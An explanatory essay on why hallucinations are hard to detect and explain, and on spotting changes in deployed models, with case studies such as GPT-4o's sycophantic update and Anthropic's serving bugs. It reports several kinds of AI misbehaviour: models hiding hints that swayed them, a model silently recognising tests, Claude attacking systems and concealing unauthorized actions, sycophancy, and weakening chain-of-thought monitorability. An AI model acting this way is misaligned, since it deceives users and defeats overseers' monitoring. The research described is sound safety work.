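Allowing a detector to answer "unsure" doesn't remove the limit. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers systems that may abstain from answering yes-or-no questions. In a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program can answer "yes" for every provable statement and "no" for every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the others. A detector that never made a mistake would therefore have to abstain on some statements that can be proved or refuted.

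Imamura notes that this result gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate. The result also doesn't apply to some narrower subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can decide whether any statement is true.

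## Can anyone explain why a given prompt produced a given answer?

Even a perfect detector of false statements wouldn't show where a false statement came from, which an operator often needs to know to fix the problem. Suppose a monitor flags the claim that the composer died in 1781. The model may have copied the year from a mistaken page that the software retrieved, picked it up from the user's question, learned it from faulty training text, or guessed. The operator couldn't identify the source from a detector's score of 0.73, and deleting the page would help only if the error came from there.

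An explanation has to identify a cause, meaning something that would have changed the answer if it had been different. A plausible story about the answer isn't enough. Because models choose tokens partly at random, it is better to compare probabilities than single answers:

effect = P(answer | original prompt) − P(answer | prompt with the suspected cause changed)

If the model writes 1781 with probability 0.9 when the prompt includes the retrieved page and 0.2 when it doesn't, the page's effect on that probability is 0.7.

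### How much the wording matters

Anyone with access to a model can change a prompt and see how that affects the answer. But answers also depend on details that nobody would think of as reasons.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, studied one such detail. Researchers often put a few sample questions and answers in a prompt before the real question, separated by a comma, a line break or some other character. Su and colleagues tried 30 separators and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with topics from history to mathematics, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst separator was 18 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B.

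On a test of common-sense questions, the accuracy gap between separators was 40 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 29 for the smaller 8B version, so the larger model was no steadier. GPT-4o's MMLU score ranged from 79% with "@" to 33% with "?", but the 33% is an outlier, since the average across separators was 69% with a standard deviation of 9 points. All of these models date from 2024, and Su and colleagues used a deliberately simple prompt format, so the gaps may be smaller for current chatbots. Telling the model which separator to expect helped, raising Qwen's accuracy by 14 points.

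A change in average accuracy doesn't explain a particular answer, because a wording might be worse for every question, or it might suit some questions and not others. In a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured how much each of these effects contributes. Across four models, the interaction between the wording and the specific example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. Users therefore can't rely on learning one good way to ask, and an explanation that holds for one question may not hold for the next.

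Sadrieh traced part of the problem to training. When a model learns from several wordings of the same instruction, for 57% of its adjustable numbers at least two of the wordings push the number in opposite directions. Resolving these conflicts during training nearly halved the variability on individual examples in some models, with little loss of accuracy, but only someone who can retrain the model can do this.

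Repeating a prompt doesn't show how much the answer depends on the prompt's wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models received the same data on gene activity and two similarly worded requests for a ranked list of 20 genes. For some models the two lists hardly overlapped, even when each wording gave nearly the same list on every run. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both repeat a single wording, so they would find little variation here. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's confidence is related to how consistent its answers are when a prompt is reworded, so token probabilities may give some warning.

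### Removing parts of the prompt

Software can find out which part of a prompt affected the answer by removing or replacing one part at a time and calculating the effect with the formula above. This is easiest with access to token probabilities, because without them the software has to estimate each probability by sampling many answers.

Removing one part at a time can miss a cause that appears twice. Suppose the software retrieved two pages that both give 1781:

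| Pages in the prompt | Probability that the model writes 1781 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Page A | 0.9 |
| Page B | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Removing either page from the full prompt changes nothing, so each page appears to have no effect. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this mistake by averaging the change each part makes when it is added, across every possible order of adding the parts. Page A raises the probability by 0.7 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. Page B has the same value, and the two add up to the full 0.7.

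*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) used Shapley values to measure how features of a prompt affected accuracy on a very simple task, deciding whether an item belongs to a set. The features included wording, punctuation and whether the prompt gave the set or the item first. The order consistently affected accuracy, although it doesn't change the right answer. These values describe accuracy over many questions, so they don't identify the cause of any one answer. According to the paper, other explanation methods can also give different results.

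The computation needed for Shapley values also grows rapidly with the number of parts in a prompt. A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so two pages need four measurements but 20 sentences need more than a million. Software can test a random sample of the combinations instead, but the estimate is then less certain. Even removing one sentence at a time takes a lot of computation for a long document. A contract with 2,000 sentences of 25 tokens each has 50,000 tokens, and processing it again without each sentence in turn would take about 100 million tokens to explain one answer. The software could test whole sections first and then smaller parts of the influential ones, but it might miss two distant clauses that matter only in combination.

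Deleting text also creates a new prompt, which may read oddly. If changing a separator can alter an answer, deleting a sentence can too, for reasons unrelated to the sentence's content. Replacing "1781" with "1783" on the retrieved page is a cleaner test because it keeps the format the same, but someone would only try it if they already suspected the year.

None of these methods can trace an error to the training text. If the model learned the wrong year from that text, removing the composer's name from the question would change the answer, but this would show only that the question was about the composer.

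### The model's account of its own reasoning

Reading the model's own explanation takes much less computation. Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning that comes before the answer. It often looks like an explanation, and researchers have tested whether it mentions what actually caused the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by adding a misleading hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B. They look for answers that the hint influenced, then check whether the model mentioned it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a well-known test of this kind, found that models do not always mention the hints that influenced them.

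*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a larger test of 12 open-weight models that write a "thinking" text before the answer they show the user. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

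Someone who read only the answers would find no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with 12% for someone who also read the thinking text. The rates varied widely between models and types of hint.

The 12% figure probably understates the problem in ordinary use. A planted hint is conspicuous, whereas a model is unlikely to mention that a separator or a turn of phrase affected its answer. Even when a model mentions a hint, it may not explain how the hint affected the answer. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had planted the hint. A user reading the reasoning behind an ordinary answer would need a separate experiment on the prompt to find out whether that reasoning gives the real cause.

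Written reasoning can also be misleading without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which a model took a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own solutions in a separate session, it identified an illogical step in all 13 that had a confirmed error of this kind. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of these errors. However, Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, which weakens this evidence.

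Chains of thought are still useful for some kinds of monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading them can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only a model's actions and final outputs. Reading them may help less with factual errors. A model benefits from writing down its plan for a long series of actions, but it can produce a wrong year without writing any reasoning about it.

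Models' written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

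### How a familiar name can cause a hallucination

Researchers with white-box access can look for the causes of an answer in the model's computation. A probe can find a pattern that accompanies hallucinations, but this doesn't show that the pattern causes them. To test that, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activity as "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or sport. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) identifies features that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't, and shows that they affect whether the model treats a question as answerable.

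In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They replaced part of the model with a network of 30 million features that approximately reproduces that part's activity. For a given prompt, they could then calculate how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the next token. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from prompt to output.

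When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph linked Dallas to Texas, and then linked Texas and features for "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers checked it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This meets the standard for an explanation, because changing the proposed cause changed the answer as predicted.

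Researchers used the same method to study hallucination. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball".

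This mechanism can misfire. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model couldn't recall a paper by him. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model answered that it couldn't name one.

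The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features directly.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate known-entity features | The model names a seemingly random sport |
| Batson's paper | Activate known-answer features | The model hallucinates |
| Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppress known-entity features | The model eventually declines to answer |
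| Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | The model sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name features | The model does not decline |

Most of these results fit the proposed mechanism, but the last one doesn't. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal level of activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the explanation.

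A probe that mainly detects unfamiliarity could miss the Karpathy error, because the name is well known and only the link to the paper is false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* that internal states reflect patterns of knowledge recall, not truthfulness. That is probably too sweeping, because some probes work on mathematical errors, but it fits this case well.

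### How much of an answer the tracing explains

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they estimate that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph traces a single output token, so a full account of a page of text would need hundreds of graphs. People must also label the features and group them by hand, so the method can't explain an answer while the model is producing it.

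Two of their medical examples show how uneven the results are. In one, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The model had to choose one further symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The graph showed that features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, drove the choice, although the prompt never mentions the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

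The other patient was a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the graph didn't make clear why the model chose it. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, contributed to the answer but received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing possible diagnoses. A doctor using such a tool would get a clear reason in one case and an ambiguous one in another, and couldn't know in advance which to expect.

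Some of the missing information lies outside the graph. The replacement network doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. They also take the model's attention as given. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and it seems to matter for prompt sensitivity, because Su and colleagues found that good separators made the model attend more to the parts of the examples it needed. A graph could show what happened to information after attention moved it, but not why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another, so current tracing can't fully explain the effect of even a single character.

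### From full explanations to partial tools

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since stopped aiming for a full explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems where the team can measure progress. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, it had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this has proved difficult. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

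Finding causes is still part of that work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context drove its decisions. But specialists carry out these investigations after serious incidents, and nobody could investigate every doubtful date in a chatbot's answers as closely.

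Translating internal activity into ordinary language has been more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn a hidden state into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone:

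hidden state → description → rebuilt hidden state

Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt state close to the original, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this method and found cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't mention it. They confirmed the findings with other methods. Such checks are important because the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the two copies could in principle develop wording that helps to rebuild the state but misleads a human reader.

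An accurate description of a hidden state doesn't by itself explain the answer, since the model may not have used the information. To find out, someone has to change the state and see whether the answer changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including some that never appear in its output, and then intervened on those concepts to test their effects.

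Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their main purpose is to catch misaligned behaviour that the model doesn't put into words, rather than factual errors.

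## Can anyone tell in real time that a deployed model has changed?

Statistical tests that compare a deployed model's answers over time can show quickly and cheaply that its behaviour has changed. Finding out whether the model has become less accurate takes much longer, because someone has to establish which answers are right. In the best-documented cases, companies took between a few days and several weeks to recognise a problem, and they relied heavily on users' complaints.

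### What can change behind the same name

A product such as ChatGPT consists of a model and the software around it. Anything in the table can change while the product's name stays the same.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer trains the model further |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | A new instruction tells the model to be brief |
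| Default settings | The model spends less time reasoning |
| Serving software and hardware | A bug affects which tokens the software picks |
| Retrieved documents | The search index adds a mistaken page |
| Users' questions | More people ask about tax in the weeks before a deadline |

Developers often change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). One name can also refer to two models at once. According to *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), ChatGPT subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while the coding agent Codex and the ChatGPT Work service kept the July version.

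A change in users' questions can look like a change in the model. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of cooking questions and 10% of legal ones. If legal questions grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Changes in use seem to partly explain the growing complaints in autumn 2025 that OpenAI's Codex agent had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team's own use of the agent and its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of a problem. A group of engineers spent a week testing possible causes and found no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug affecting less than 0.25% of sessions could make the model switch languages mid-answer.

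But people were also using Codex differently. They had connected more external tools to it, and more of their sessions had grown so long that the software had to replace the conversation with a summary. The team's tests confirmed that the model did worse the more often this happened in a session. The engineers also found that an update had added two newline characters to the text sent to the model. Su and colleagues showed that a single character can strongly affect accuracy, but the team concluded that these two made no difference.

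An operator can rule out changes in users' questions by sending the same test prompts every day, but this detects only the kinds of change the prompts were written to reveal.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

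Before its release, the update generally did well on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users.

User approval was a poor way to detect sycophancy, since people may enjoy being agreed with. It probably also helped cause it. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

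OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, although OpenAI had made the original change itself and knew when it had happened.

A hallucination detector might not have helped, because a model can encourage a rash decision without stating anything false. The case also showed that OpenAI had mostly used hallucination tests to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to start treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify.

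### Three bugs that looked like random variation

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the software that runs the models.

| Bug | Began | Fixed or reversed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts |
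| Output corruption | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers, and obvious errors in some code |
| Token selection error | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made the error more common. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

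The reports also contradicted each other. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes a bad line of code and then corrects it can still pass a test of the finished program. The token selection error was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

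Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the bugs on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began. Anthropic had fixed that error on all its own platforms by 16 September, but was still rolling out the fix on Amazon's cloud service when it published its account.

As one simple remedy, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to the checks it runs when it releases software. Like the equation checks described earlier, this test works because software can recognise the fault without knowing the right answer. For less obvious faults, the company planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

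### A similar case in 2026

Users complained about Claude Code again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes that affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In this case, the company's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the decline. Users said they would rather have the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

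An update on 26 March was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The update had passed human and software reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

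On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

None of these changes affected customers who used the models through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to a model. An outside monitor testing the models through the API would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in Claude Code. Anthropic says that users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples online made it possible to find and fix the problems.

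### When a change of habit looks like a loss of skill

Outside researchers have also tried to measure changes in deployed models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

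Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without checking any of the numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version tended to call them prime and the June version tended to call them not prime. Much of the apparent loss of skill was therefore a change in the model's default answer.

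Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 numbers that were not prime. Accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Because the March score is well above that, a change in the model's default answer may not explain the whole fall.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors. A person copying the code could ignore the marks, but a company's software would have failed if it ran the output automatically.

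### Testing whether a model is still the same

Customers usually can't see a developer's release records, but they can test whether a model's answers still come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to a set of prompts in two periods, or from two providers, and measure how similar they are:

difference = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

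Suppose a customer asks ten times when the obscure composer died, and gets 1781 eight times and 1783 twice. A month later, the customer asks ten more times and gets each year five times. Let the similarity be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Treating these shares as probabilities, two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new answers match with probability 0.50, and an old answer matches a new one with probability 0.50. The difference is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. It would be 0 if the shares were the same in both periods.

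Chance alone could produce a difference this large. To estimate how often, the software can repeatedly divide the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten. About 35% of these random divisions give a difference of 0.18 or more, so the evidence from this one prompt is weak. The full test combines many prompts. With an average of ten answers per prompt, its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77% across a range of altered models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the models Meta had released.

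Tracking token probabilities takes less computation but requires gray-box access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and record the log probabilities the model gives its top candidates. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares their averages over many requests. It detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

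Neither test shows whether a model has become better or worse. The composer died in 1783, so in the example the model improved from 20% to 50% correct. If the old and new answers were swapped, the model would have become worse, but the difference would still be 0.18. A very sensitive test can also flag a harmless change, such as a move to new hardware that shifts every probability slightly.

These tests can also miss faults that affect few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, a customer would have to send about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and one odd answer among 370 would be hard to notice.

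### How many answers it takes to detect a rise in hallucinations

To find out whether a model has become less accurate, an operator can label a random sample of answers from each period and compare the hallucination rates. The sample has to be large because hallucination rates vary by chance. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size. The number of answers needed in each period is then roughly:

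n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true hallucination rates in the two periods, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the bracketed term is 0.0475 + 0.0564 = 0.1039, and the squared difference is 0.0001. The operator therefore needs about 8,150 correctly labelled answers from each period.

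Automatic labels contain errors, which make the change harder to see. The web-search system that Obeso and colleagues used to label names and dates had 80.6% recall and a 15.8% false positive rate. If a labeller made errors at the same rates on whole answers, it would flag this share of them:

share flagged = 0.806 × p + 0.158 × (1 − p)

When the true hallucination rate rises from 5% to 6%, the share of answers flagged rises only from 19.0% to 19.7%. By the sample-size formula, detecting that increase requires about 58,000 answers per period. The table also includes larger changes.

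| Hallucination rate rises from 5% to | Answers per period, correct labels | Answers per period, labeller with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8,150 | 58,000 |
| 7% | 2,200 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 430 | 2,400 |

A large public chatbot produces 58,000 answers very quickly, so the time and cost of labelling them limit how soon a change can be detected. A team that could check 500 answers a day would need 16 days to label 8,150. An automatic labeller would be faster, but its error rates would have to stay the same. If its false positive rate rose from 15.8% to 16.5%, the share of answers flagged would increase as much as if the model's hallucination rate had risen from 5% to 6%.

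The routing error at Anthropic shows that a fault is harder to detect when it affects fewer requests. Suppose the error raised the hallucination rate on misrouted requests from 5% to 50% (an invented figure, since Anthropic did not publish one). When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall rate would have risen only to 5.36%, and detecting the rise would have required about 59,000 correctly labelled answers per period. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, the rate would have reached 12.2%, and about 230 answers would have been enough. A monitor based on hallucination rates could have found the bug quickly at its peak but would probably have missed it for most of August.

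A developer that still has the old version can detect a change with fewer prompts by giving both versions the same ones. Suppose the new version introduces an error on 2% of prompts and corrects one on 1%. The hallucination rate again rises by one percentage point, but about 2,350 prompts are enough to detect it, because prompts on which both versions are right or both are wrong no longer add noise. This requires correct labels and prompts that resemble what users ask. It also works only if the developer suspects a particular change and can reproduce it, which was difficult with the bugs in Claude's software.

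Frequent testing brings more false alarms. An operator that compares answers every day at the 5% significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changed. Testing 50 subjects separately would produce two or three a day. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the operator then needs larger samples or more time to detect a real change.

### What practitioners say is missing

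Companies and government agencies report many of the same difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) collects their views in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as NIST AI 800-4. In 2025 NIST held three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by kind of monitoring and kind of problem. This method can show which problems practitioners raise, but not how common each one is or how well any monitoring tool works.

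One problem was a lack of ground truth. Participants wanted better collections of correct answers, and the literature describes labels for live systems as often late, expensive or impossible to get. Rao and colleagues also found that organisations need baselines (records of normal performance) and thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review. A baseline is hard to maintain when the product keeps changing. For example, figures for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol may not apply to the August version.

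Participants also had trouble detecting drift, a gradual change in a system's performance or in the data it receives. One asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Another asked how responding quickly to monitoring results affects measurements of drift, since each correction changes the system being measured. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the findings, also lists how often to monitor as an open question.

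The information needed to detect a change is often divided between organisations. A developer may not know how its customers use a model unless they tell it, and customers can't see what the developer has changed. A business may not even know which models its staff use, because some employees use personal accounts for certain questions. Participants also said it was unclear what to do once a monitor has found an anomaly.

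Privacy limits what developers can examine. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also prevent sharing. Grouping conversations before anyone reads them protects users but removes details that could reveal a fault. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, including some that the engineers needed to reproduce bugs.

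Developers therefore depend on people who choose to report a problem, and these people may not be typical. One workshop participant warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy. OpenAI's Codex team made reports more useful by linking each one to the exact hardware that processed the conversation. With better tools and more feedback, its engineers began sorting through more than 100 reports a day, all about answers that users had already received.
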